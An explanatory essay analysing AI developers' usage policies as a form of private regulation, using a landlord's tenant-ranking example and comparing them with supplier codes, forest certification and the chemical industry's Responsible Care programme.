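# AI Developers' Usage Policies as Private Regulation

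## What is private regulation, and why count an AI usage policy as a case of it?

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Developers publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which are binding lists of forbidden and conditional uses. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied older arrangements like these as private regulation, meaning rules of conduct that firms or associations write and enforce instead of a state. One example is certification, in which an outside body states that a product or site, such as a forest, meets a published standard. Another is the supplier code of conduct, a set of labour, safety or environmental rules that a buyer imposes on its suppliers by contract.

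Suppose that in December 2026 a landlord in Denver wants Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank sixty applications for one flat. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists ranking rental applications as a high-risk use and sets two conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the ranking must meaningfully review it before the landlord acts on it, and the landlord must tell the applicants that AI produced it. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an online tracker of such terms.

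A Colorado statute on the same subject, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. A landlord who lets software materially influence a decision on a residential lease will have to give notice beforehand, explain a refusal within thirty days and, if the rejected applicant asks, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Anthropic is stricter about human review, which it wants before any decision that rests on the ranking, but it does not ask for an explanation.

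Other laws already bind the landlord. Anti-discrimination statutes apply whatever tool does the sorting, and the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1196* (2026), which became law in June, requires landlords to describe the factors they consider and name any outside screening service. But on whether a person has to check the model's ranking, Anthropic's terms will give the landlord an answer some weeks before the Colorado act does.

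Many landlords will never read those terms. They will buy screening software from a deployer, a business that builds a product on someone else's model or resells access to it. Anthropic counts the end users of such products among its own users, so the condition formally applies to these landlords too.

### Neighbouring documents

Developers publish several other documents about their models that are easy to confuse with usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman 2024) compares these documents with the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) A model card is the fact sheet that accompanies a model. It lists intended uses and uses that the developer considers out of scope, but it is not an enforceable contract, so ignoring it would not normally be a breach.

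A model behaviour policy governs the model instead of the customer. Developers implement it through training or output filters, so that the model declines certain requests. The two policies do not always cover the same conduct. Anthropic points out that a user who runs into one of its automatic blocks has not necessarily broken its usage policy. Conversely, the model can produce an ordinary ranking, and the landlord can then break the usage policy by acting on it without review.

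A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, binds the developer and places no duties on a landlord who uses its model. The company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a stronger model.

### Who does the regulator's work

Scott, in *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, lists the three parts that conventionally make up a regulatory regime: norms or goals, a way to detect departures from them, and a way to change the behaviour that departs. Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, a study of how contracts and certificates came to regulate alongside American environmental statutes, also counts resolving disputes, which makes four tasks. The table uses Anthropic's policy as the example of a usage policy and Colorado's act as the example of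 a statute.

| Task | Certification scheme | Supplier code | Usage policy | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | A private standards body, often with firms and campaigners taking part | The buyer | The developer | The legislature; the attorney general adds detailed rules |
| Monitoring | Outside inspectors | The buyer, or inspectors it hires | The developer's safeguards staff and their detection tools | The attorney general; landlords must keep records for three years |
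| Sanctioning | The certifier withholds or withdraws the certificate | The buyer ends the contract or does not renew it | The developer warns, throttles, suspends or cuts off the user | The attorney general sues, usually after allowing sixty days to put things right |
| Hearing appeals | The scheme's own complaints process, or an arbitrator | The buyer, or an arbitrator | The developer, if it offers an appeal | The courts |

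Under a usage policy, one company holds all four jobs. Klyman found that developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners, and that they alone decide what counts as acceptable. Appeals are the least developed part. Of 14 developers that had supplied information for transparency reports by 2024, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal against a penalty and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons for one. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) read the terms of 13 generative AI services from early 2023. Even where users helped to flag bad content, the provider made the final decision on what broke the rules and what the penalty should be. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told its users, "We are not a democracy." Some of this has surely changed since, but the company still holds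 all four jobs.

The developer can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the policy's high-risk conditions to output that reaches consumers, excluding dealings between businesses, and described the policy as "a living document". Colorado's attorney general, by contrast, must give public notice, take written comments and hold at least one hearing before adopting rules under the act.

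Neither arrangement gives the rejected applicant much recourse. The applicant has no contract with Anthropic to enforce. Under the Colorado act, the applicant may ask the landlord for reconsideration but gains no new right to sue, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties.

Monitoring is another difficulty. Anthropic may be able to detect a request to rank sixty tenants, but it cannot see whether anybody in the landlord's office then reads the applications. Such a use is a monitoring gap, meaning that a private rule covers it but the rule-maker cannot observe it or does not check. The gap is wider for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers.

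### Binding suppliers and binding customers

Büthe (2010), in *Private Regulation in the Global Economy*, divides the parties to a private rule into those who call for it, those who make it, and its "targets", who are supposed to obey it. Supplier codes and usage policies look alike in these terms, because in each case a company makes the rule and its targets have a contract with that company. But a retailer's supplier code binds the factories it buys from, whereas Anthropic's usage policy binds its customers, such as the landlord or the software firm that serves the landlord.

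So enforcement has different consequences for the two rule-makers. A retailer that drops a factory over blocked fire exits has to find another, which may be slow and expensive, but it keeps its own customers and may even please them. A developer that suspends a customer loses that customer's fees, possibly to a rival. A usage policy can also reduce sales before anyone breaks it. Klyman suggests that some developers release models without one because a client's cautious lawyers might otherwise recommend a competitor's unrestricted model. Certification falls somewhere between these two cases, since the producer commonly pays for its own audit.

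How much this matters will depend on the customer. One landlord's subscription is worth little to a large developer, and banning a fraudster may spare the company a lawsuit or a scandal. A developer will probably be most tempted to ignore a breach when the customer pays a lot and outsiders are unlikely to notice. This prediction is based on incentives and needs checking against what developers actually do.

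### Before the law, in place of it, inside it

Anticipation means that a private rule exists before a public law with similar content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, required professional review and disclosure for decisions on eligibility for housing, including leases. Colorado's duties will start two and a half years after that date. Anthropic's condition therefore came before any Colorado duty took effect, but not before the state enacted an earlier AI act in May 2024, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a law firm's briefing. Colorado postponed that act and then replaced it in May 2026 before it ever took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

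Substitution means that a private rule reduces the demand for a public law or takes its place. According to Vandenbergh, American corporations reported that their supply contracts regulated their use of toxic substances more than the federal toxics statute did, in a period when Congress had passed no major environmental statute for more than twenty years. The contracts plainly did what a stronger statute might have done. It is much harder to establish whether they also reduced the demand for one, because that depends on what Congress would have done without them. Vandenbergh would be surprised if no companies had used private schemes to displace stricter rules.

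Absorption means that a public law adopts a private rule, refers to it, or makes it enforceable. The Colorado General Assembly excluded general-purpose chatbots from its definition of automated decision-making technology, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for decisions on matters such as leases, and that an acceptable use policy prohibits the use of its output in those decisions. A private document therefore helps determine whether the statute applies. However, Anthropic permits the ranking of tenants after human review, and this conditional permission does not appear to satisfy the requirement of a prohibition.

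One rule can pass through all three. Suppose a developer requires human review of tenant rankings years before any legislature considers the issue. Some states might then decide not to legislate because developers' terms already cover it, while another copies the requirement into law. The attorney general of that state then enforces the rule, and the developer can no longer repeal it by changing its usage policy.

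### Is it only a contract?

A sceptic could object that a usage policy is not regulation but a contract term, like a ban on subletting in a lease, and that its real purpose is to shift blame. There is good evidence for that purpose. Edwards and colleagues found that all 13 services put liability for copyright infringement on the user, and that some, including ChatGPT, also required users to indemnify the provider (cover its losses from claims over their use). They call this pattern a "platformisation paradigm", in which model providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social media companies did before them, even though the model, not the user, generates the content. Klyman also sees usage policies as a way to shift responsibility, and adds that a firm that spends nothing on enforcement can publish one as public relations at no cost.

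Colorado's act does not make a developer liable in a discrimination case for a use that it did not intend, document, market or contract for, and a ban in its usage policy would presumably help the developer prove this. But if the developer did intend the use, the act voids any contract clause that makes the deployer pay for the developer's own part in the discrimination.

Work on private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules, here through contract, answers the sceptic. Its central claim is that a rule's legal form does not determine what the rule does. When a developer imposes the same terms on everyone who uses its model, and individuals cannot negotiate them, the terms operate as general rules, unlike a lease that binds one tenant. The developer also watches for breaches and punishes them. A rule can still count as regulation if the company that wrote it acted out of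 self-interest. Vandenbergh reports that American corporations spent over $500 million a year on private environmental investigations tied to commercial deals, while the federal environmental agency's enforcement office had an annual budget of about $400 million. Much of the corporate spending was for self-protection, but it could still serve as a check on pollution.

Scholars who use the term do not always approve of what it describes. Edwards and colleagues, writing about the law as of spring 2024, judged private ordering "probably the most significant current form of governance" for foundation models, but argued that democratic legislation should control the risks. They would extend the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to model providers, so that users get clear rules, reasons for decisions and a real way to appeal them.

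Edwards and colleagues also disagree with Klyman, who calls acceptable use policies legally binding. They group the policies with codes and statements of principle, as softer and less enforceable than terms and conditions. The accounts differ partly because Klyman counted only restrictions that a developer had written into its terms of service or model licence, or had tied to those documents.

The private-ordering argument does not cover every clause in a usage policy, because Vandenbergh limits private governance to the pursuit of public ends. Of the 30 policies that Klyman read, 22 banned either training other models on the developer's outputs or building a competing service, and such rules chiefly protect the developer's business. Unenforced policies are harder to classify. By 2024, Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman expects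 corporate users to comply anyway because they dislike legal risk, but doubts that such policies fundamentally change what the average individual does.

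## What do AI usage policies forbid and require, and what legal force do they have?

Anthropic's current policy has three layers. Fifteen sections of prohibitions apply to every user and every use. Further requirements apply when someone uses Claude for advice or decisions that could seriously affect a person, or to control equipment that could injure someone. A shorter set of rules covers chatbots, products for minors, and agents, systems in which the model carries out a task by itself using tools such as a browser or an email account. The Denver landlord who wants Claude to rank sixty applications has to check all three layers.

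### The landlord's case, clause by clause

Many of the universal prohibitions concern serious crimes, such as fraud, spreading malware or sexually exploiting children. Others go well beyond the criminal law. Anthropic forbids plagiarism, erotic chats and, since November, sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. According to an October CBS News report, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company will apply the cruelty rule only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration or model testing.

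Four of the universal prohibitions are relevant to the landlord. Anthropic forbids any use that breaks the law where the user is, so from January a landlord who uses Claude in breach of the Colorado act will also breach the usage policy. It forbids discrimination on grounds including race, religion and disability. It forbids scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent, and asking Claude to pick out the most reliable applicants comes close to that. It also forbids tracking people's online activities without their consent, even through previously collected data. Having Claude go through sixty strangers' social media posts would probably break that rule, and reviewing the results afterwards would not change that.

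Housing is one of Anthropic's eleven "high-risk areas", which also include credit, insurance and employment. The housing clause covers approving, denying or ranking applications, ending a tenancy and starting an eviction. Anthropic defines a qualified reviewer as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence if the law requires one for the work. A landlord who has let flats for years presumably qualifies, but a new temp probably does not. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision, but Anthropic sets no minimum time or depth for the review. A landlord who tells applicants that AI produced the ranking need not name Claude.

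Some similar uses fall outside these requirements. The landlord may have Claude apply a fixed rule, such as a minimum income of three times the rent, because the model then exercises no judgement about the person. Claude may also summarise the applications for the landlord to read, as long as the summary is not itself the recommendation. The distinction is slight, since a summary that puts the strongest candidates first is almost a ranking. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for housing decisions. That makes sense here, because accepting one of the sixty applicants for the flat means rejecting the other fifty-nine.

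Suppose the landlord also sets up a Claude agent to answer applicants' emails. The agent must disclose at the start that it is AI. The landlord is responsible for everything the agent does through its tools, so if the agent sends rejections overnight, before anyone has looked at the ranking, the landlord has broken the review rule. If the agent also controls electronic locks that could trap someone, and no person approves each action, the rules for physical equipment apply. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must keep the equipment within safe limits. The guidelines for minors would not affect this landlord because they concern products that children use directly.

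### Five developers on the same subjects

Other developers would set the landlord similar but vaguer rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in housing without human review. OpenAI separately forbids evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. If a tenant ranking counts as such an evaluation, it would be forbidden even with human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated housing decisions that materially harm someone's rights.

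SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs the Grok models and replaces a policy published under the name xAI, lists high-stakes automated decisions about housing among its examples of failing to comply with the law. It is therefore unclear whether SpaceXSI forbids all such decisions or only illegal ones.

Meta is the open-weight developer in this comparison. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a ban on unlawful activity, including violence, terrorism and harm to children. On more specific subjects, the table uses Klyman's reading of Meta's policy for Llama 2, an earlier model, as it stood in April 2024. The other rows describe the 2024 and 2026 policies named above.

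| Developer | Weapons | Surveillance | Elections | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making or operating weapons, conventional ones included | Bans tracking people without consent, predictive policing, and building tools for either | Bans deception, voter suppression and disruption, but has no general ban on campaigning | Bans all sexually explicit content |
| OpenAI | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, conventional ones included | Bans unauthorised monitoring and live biometric identification in public places | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans non-consensual content, sexual violence and sexualising minors; no general ban for adults |
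| Google | No separate weapons rule; bans inciting violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Bans pornography, with possible exceptions such as art and education |
| SpaceXSI | Bans biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction | No general surveillance rule; bans stalking, doxing and espionage | No election rule; general bans on fake accounts and deceptive impersonation | Bans sexualised images of real people and sexualising children |
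| Meta, Llama 2 | Bans weapons-related content | Not among the developers that Klyman names as restricting surveillance | No ban on political content | Among adult content, bans only prostitution and sexual violence |

A blank space in such a table doesn't necessarily mean that a use is allowed. All these developers also forbid illegal uses in general, and a model may refuse a request that no policy mentions.

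Developers' policies differ most sharply on elections. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page explaining how the company interprets its rule, allows a candidate to use the model to draft a speech that a person will deliver. A campaign may not use it to write segmented messages for distribution or to decide which voter should receive which message. OpenAI requires human review of automated high-stakes actions in housing, but it prohibits these campaign messages even if a human checks every one. Its reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic no longer bans campaigning as such, though its rules on privacy, consent and deception would still apply to the same messages.

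Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons rules cover rifles as well as nerve agents, while SpaceXSI's policy names only weapons capable of mass harm, along with a broad ban on critically harming human life. A manufacturer of hunting rifles could probably find a developer willing to serve it, and so could a business that sells erotic fiction for adults. Anthropic and Google would turn the fiction business away, but OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's policies don't seem to prohibit its work if the characters are invented adults.

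### How much the policies agreed in 2024

Klyman measured this variation across 30 developers. For each one, he looked for restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the licence of its flagship model, and then in any separate document that either of these made binding. He read the policies line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, which produced 127 categories. On a second pass, he gave each developer a 1 for a category if its policy named that use in nearly identical language, and a 0 otherwise.

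The number of prohibited uses varied widely among developers. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named 6. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibitions and closed developers 20, which is surprising because open-weight developers have less power to enforce their policies. Klyman suggests that this weaker enforcement partly explains the difference, since developers may lose little by writing a long list that nobody can enforce against individual users. Open-weight developers also often reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions, and many open-weight developers with no policy were not in the sample.

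Misinformation and harassment were the most common specific prohibitions, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Harm to children appeared in 21, political content in 9, and weapons and surveillance in 7 each. These figures count only explicit wording, so they can understate what developers prohibit. For example, the nine policies that did not mention harm to children still covered most of it, because all 30 prohibited illegal content.

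Klyman measured the similarity of two policies as the share of the 127 categories that both developers prohibited or neither did. Two policies therefore count as agreeing on any use that neither one mentions. The Technology Innovation Institute and Together, a Californian company with 7 prohibitions, would have agreed on about 90% of categories even if they had no prohibitions in common.

Agreement was much lower among developers with long lists. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, sold access to models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic agreed with each of the six on less than 60% of categories, differing on at least 51. Length does not fully explain this, because if all 44 uses Meta named had also been on Anthropic's list of 69, the two would have agreed on about 80% of categories.

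A deployer such as Amazon sells models from several developers whose usage policies differ. It could build separate filters for each developer's policy, or apply the strictest rule on every subject to every model and annoy customers who chose a more permissive model. Klyman found little evidence that deployers had used the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

Since then, surveys of downloadable models have found that many have no usage rules. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, reports in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that nearly 60% of models labelled "open" had no licence. About 23% used Apache 2.0, a common software licence that does not restrict what people do with a model. A small but growing share had custom licences such as Meta's. These figures count every model equally, regardless of how widely it is used. Even so,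 they suggest that Klyman's sample, which he chose because its members had policies, is much more heavily regulated than open-weight models generally.

### One author, who can also revise

Because the developer alone writes the rules, it can withdraw them without anyone else's agreement. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line that had prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier, as Klyman notes. OpenAI's changelog describes that month's revision as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services, but does not mention the deletion.

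The changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, and some changed how the company regulates as well as what it prohibits. At first, businesses building on OpenAI's models had to wait for approval of their applications. The company dropped the wait in October 2022 and the duty to register applications a few weeks later, and said it would monitor for violations instead. In October 2026 it set out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give others direct access to its models.

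Anthropic has steadily loosened its rules on political use. The June 2024 version prohibited users from promoting any candidate, party or political issue, and from lobbying officials. In August 2025, after users complained that this rule got in the way of policy research and civic education, the company announced a narrower one that prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that the ban on personalised vote and campaign targeting was removed in November 2026. A campaign consultant who wanted to match messages to individual voters thus faced a blanket ban in June 2024 and no specific ban 29 months later, and no legislature or regulator had to approve the change.

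Rijo also noticed a change in the enforcement clause. The September 2025 version let Anthropic act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. Now it may act if it suspects that a user may have done so. This considerably widens its discretion, although the company added two milder responses at the same time, a warning and a limit on access. The reason for the change may be practical, since automated detection rarely produces certainty. But a landlord whose account Anthropic suspends by mistake will find it harder to argue that the company broke its own rules.

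Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on 8 October, describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules. The company cites, among other reasons, customer feedback, Claude's longer and more independent work, and misuse it had seen over the year, including propaganda offices and commercial firms running networks of fake accounts. Some changes made the policy stricter or more explicit. A new section brings together scattered rules on deceptive campaigns and now expressly forbids planting misleading websites to influence answers from search engines and AI systems. A company that revises its policy unilaterally therefore does not always relax it, but affected outsiders, such as tenants or voters, had no formal say in either direction.

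Users get some warning of policy changes. Anthropic published its 2026 policy five weeks before it took effect, and OpenAI gave thirty days' notice of its own. Anthropic also offers, in its *Trust & Compliance Center*, to email people when it changes the policy.

A developer can also exempt individual customers from a rule without changing it. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to partners it approves. Anthropic runs programmes through which security and life-science users can apply for looser safeguards, and it may tailor restrictions for government customers. Google permits exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government agencies to write in if the company's licence prohibits what they want to do. Someone who reads only the published policy will therefore not always know what a given customer may do.

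Open-weight developers revise their rules mostly by attaching a different licence to the next model. RedMonk (2026), a software analyst firm, describes moves toward both stricter and looser licences. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its K3 model under a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba put a smaller version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but kept commercial restrictions on the larger one.

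### From acceptance to sanction

A usage policy binds people through a contract, and the developer usually treats use of the service as agreement. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern individual accounts, include the usage policy, and a person accepts them by accessing the service. SpaceXSI and Meta have similar clauses. A user could still argue that the terms were too well hidden to be binding. American judges tend to enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, and are less likely to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page.

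Anthropic has a weaker contractual claim against a landlord who uses Claude through another company's screening software. Anthropic counts that landlord as a user, but a company cannot make a contract with someone just by defining them as a party. The software firm has to include the rules in its own contract with the landlord. Anthropic does have a contract with the software firm, and could stop all of the firm's landlords from using Claude through the software by cutting off the firm.

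Suspension is the usual sanction, mainly because the developer can easily impose it without a judge. A user who wants the account back has to appeal to the company or go to court. OpenAI promises to hear appeals. It is harder to establish how often any of this happens. Klyman reported in an earlier study that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. By 2024, 10 of the 14 developers that supplied transparency reports disclosed at least some high-level details of enforcement, though that was a different and more cooperative group.

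To win damages, a developer would have to sue, prove the breach, and normally show what the breach cost it. A landlord who skips the human review may harm sixty applicants but cost Anthropic almost nothing. The company might claim damage to its reputation, but that would be hard to prove and even harder to put a dollar figure on. It could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, but closing the account achieves nearly the same thing for free.

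Developers have more to lose from a rival that trains a model on their outputs, and OpenAI's prohibition on this is unusually detailed. It extends to labels, scoring rubrics and training tasks, even if the person who prepares them never trains a model. If a developer ever sues a customer for substantial damages under a usage policy, the case seems more likely to concern training on outputs than housing.

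Some developers also use contracts to make users cover the cost of other people's claims. Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify the company. If a rejected applicant sued Meta over a Llama model's ranking, Meta could use this clause to try to recover its losses from the landlord or the software firm, but the applicant could not use it to claim anything.

Anthropic's policy also does not give the applicant a right to sue for its breach. American contract law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person an enforceable benefit. A court would probably want clearer wording than Anthropic's description of its high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals", because a contract can protect people without giving them a right to sue. The applicant would have only whatever claims housing or discrimination law provides against the landlord.

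### When the developer has only a licence

A developer that releases a model's weights openly usually has no user accounts to suspend, so it depends on the licence to enforce its usage policy. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who uses the model to follow its acceptable use policy. For ordinary software, this kind of licence rests on copyright. The owner may forbid all copying, so it can permit copying on conditions, and someone who ignores a condition that limits the permission may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a promise. The owner can assert copyright even against people who never agreed to the licence.

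A model's weights, however, are billions of numbers that a computer sets during training. Copyright protects human expression, and it is unclear whether weights contain any. If they do not, the licence is only a contract and binds only those who accepted it. Suppose one company downloads a Llama model from Meta, adapts it and passes it to the landlord's software firm without mentioning the policy. Meta would have trouble showing that the software firm had agreed to the policy. Klyman also cites an argument that responsible AI licences, a family of licences with standard use restrictions, fail even without the copyright problem. According to that argument, they do not oblige those who accept them to enforce the restrictions on the next user, and the developer cannot sue that user directly.

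Some developers who build on a model also fail to pass on its rules. RedMonk (2026), in an analysis of licences on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, describes developers who trained models using Llama and then labelled them with an Apache licence. They had no right to do that, because they could not grant permissions they did not have. A software firm that trusted the label would see no usage policy and might never learn that one was supposed to apply.

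### Lemley and Henderson's challenge

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, made the most thorough case against relying on these terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They observed that users constantly broke the terms, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or injunctions. They thought developers had good reason not to, because many of the terms would not survive in court.

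Lemley and Henderson argued that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or most of its outputs, so a developer that purports to license them may have nothing to license. The developer can rely on contract law instead, but federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state law that creates equivalent rights, and contract law in the United States is state law. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that forbids people to copy or reuse material that copyright leaves free to everyone. Lemley and Henderson saw recent decisions moving in that direction. They found that the federal statutes on computer hacking and on circumventing digital locks offered developers limited help, and they expected bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses.

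The objection arguably has less force for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic can stop serving a customer without owning a copyright in Claude's outputs. Preemption also seems a poor fit for some clauses. A ban on training with a model's outputs is fairly close to a ban on copying, but a landlord's promise to have a person check a tenant ranking does not resemble any right of a copyright owner. That promise might well be valid, but the developer would still struggle to show any loss from its breach.

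A rule can also affect behaviour without being tested in court if companies comply to avoid legal risk, as Klyman expects. This is plausible for a large property company, whose lawyers will not want it to be the test case. It is much less plausible for someone who downloads a model at home to harass a neighbour, who is closer to the kind of user the harm-related rules target.

Lemley and Henderson saw weak enforceability as partly beneficial because they worried that enforceable terms would discourage honest research and hold back competition. They wanted legislatures, not developers, to decide which uses of AI the law should forbid. Klyman, who shares the concern about research, cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies. He also cites a letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked companies not to enforce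 their policies disproportionately against such work. OpenAI's current policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who does such testing is unlikely to face a claim for damages but could easily lose their account.

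## What did certification and supplier codes of conduct achieve, and where did their audits fail?

AI usage policies are so new that little is known about whether they change what customers do. Supplier codes and certificates have existed for more than thirty years, and researchers have compared members, audited factories and certified forests with similar ones outside the schemes. Some schemes changed behaviour and others apparently did not. Much depended on who paid the auditor and whether anyone checked the auditor's work.

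### Why companies began to regulate each other

In the 1970s Nike bought most of its running shoes from Japan. When costs rose there, it turned to South Korea and Taiwan, which supplied 86% of its athletic shoes by 1982. It later urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s more than 800 factories in 51 countries made Nike products. They employed over 600,000 people, while Nike itself employed about 24,000 (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*). Many of those factories were in countries whose governments could not fully enforce their own labour laws.

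Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, because the workers were not its employees. But campaigners who could do little about an unknown factory in Vietnam could embarrass a famous brand in the United States. Nike wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992, but bad publicity continued through the decade. In 1998 its co-founder Phil Knight conceded that its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". Other brands also wrote codes, and by 2003 the World Bank estimated there were over 1,000 corporate codes.

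In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that the public and the government considered unsafe or did not trust to control themselves. A careful company could not restore the industry's reputation alone, so it had a reason to want rules for its competitors too.

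Campaigners and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The council writes the standards for certified logging.

Distelhorst and Locke recall in *Does Compliance Pay?* that some early researchers expected pressure from consumers and activists to raise standards in places that unions and regulators did not reach. Later studies found that serious labour and environmental violations persisted among exporters subject to private rules.

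### From standard to corrective plan

Before a visit, someone has to turn a general standard into items an inspector can mark. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist of one of the world's largest auditing companies. It covers emergency preparedness with seven yes-or-no items, including blocked or locked exits, missing emergency lighting and the lack of an evacuation plan.

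Factories often get several weeks' notice of an audit. Auditors walk through the building, read payroll and time records, and interview managers and perhaps workers. Nike's basic inspection takes about a day. Its in-depth management audit takes 48 hours, spread over several days, and covers more than 80 items.

The auditors then list the violations, and the factory agrees to a corrective plan with a deadline for each one. It might have to unlock an exit immediately but get three months to install a fire door. A later audit checks the corrections and often looks at little else. If the factory has done nothing, the buyer can reduce its orders or leave, but it may set another deadline instead.

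Certification works in much the same way, except that a successful applicant gets a certificate it can show to any buyer. An FSC certificate lasts five years, and outside auditors return every year.

A determined factory can defeat many of these steps by cleaning up before an announced visit, keeping a second set of payroll records, or sending child workers home. Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are present. Differences between brands' codes also cause difficulties for honest factories. Locke and colleagues heard of suppliers that moved their fire extinguishers to suit whichever brand's auditor was coming, because each code specified a different position.

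### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

The main American trade association for chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required its roughly 180 member companies to take part. The programme had begun elsewhere in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American version had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. For example, members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes" but could choose how much to reduce and how. A company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress annually and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the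 association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

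A raw total of pounds would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore divided each release by the size of spill that triggers a duty to report an accident:

*weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)*

Arsenic has a threshold of one pound and isopropyl alcohol a threshold of 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, the researchers then predicted a plant's emissions from its number of employees. A plant that emitted more than predicted scored as dirty for its size and type. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

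Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. The data give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

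Over the same period, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore truthfully advertise large reductions since joining, even though non-members had made them as well.

King and Lenox suspected that dirty companies joined to improve their image and then did little, since outsiders could not easily tell them from diligent members. They also considered more innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, and the programme may have had benefits that emissions data do not capture, such as fewer accidents.

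They contrasted Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry. The nuclear industry's association inspected plants itself and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less with one another.

The chemical association later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. The findings from the 1990s therefore describe the version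 without outside checks and do not show how well the later one worked.

### Nike's two sets of marks

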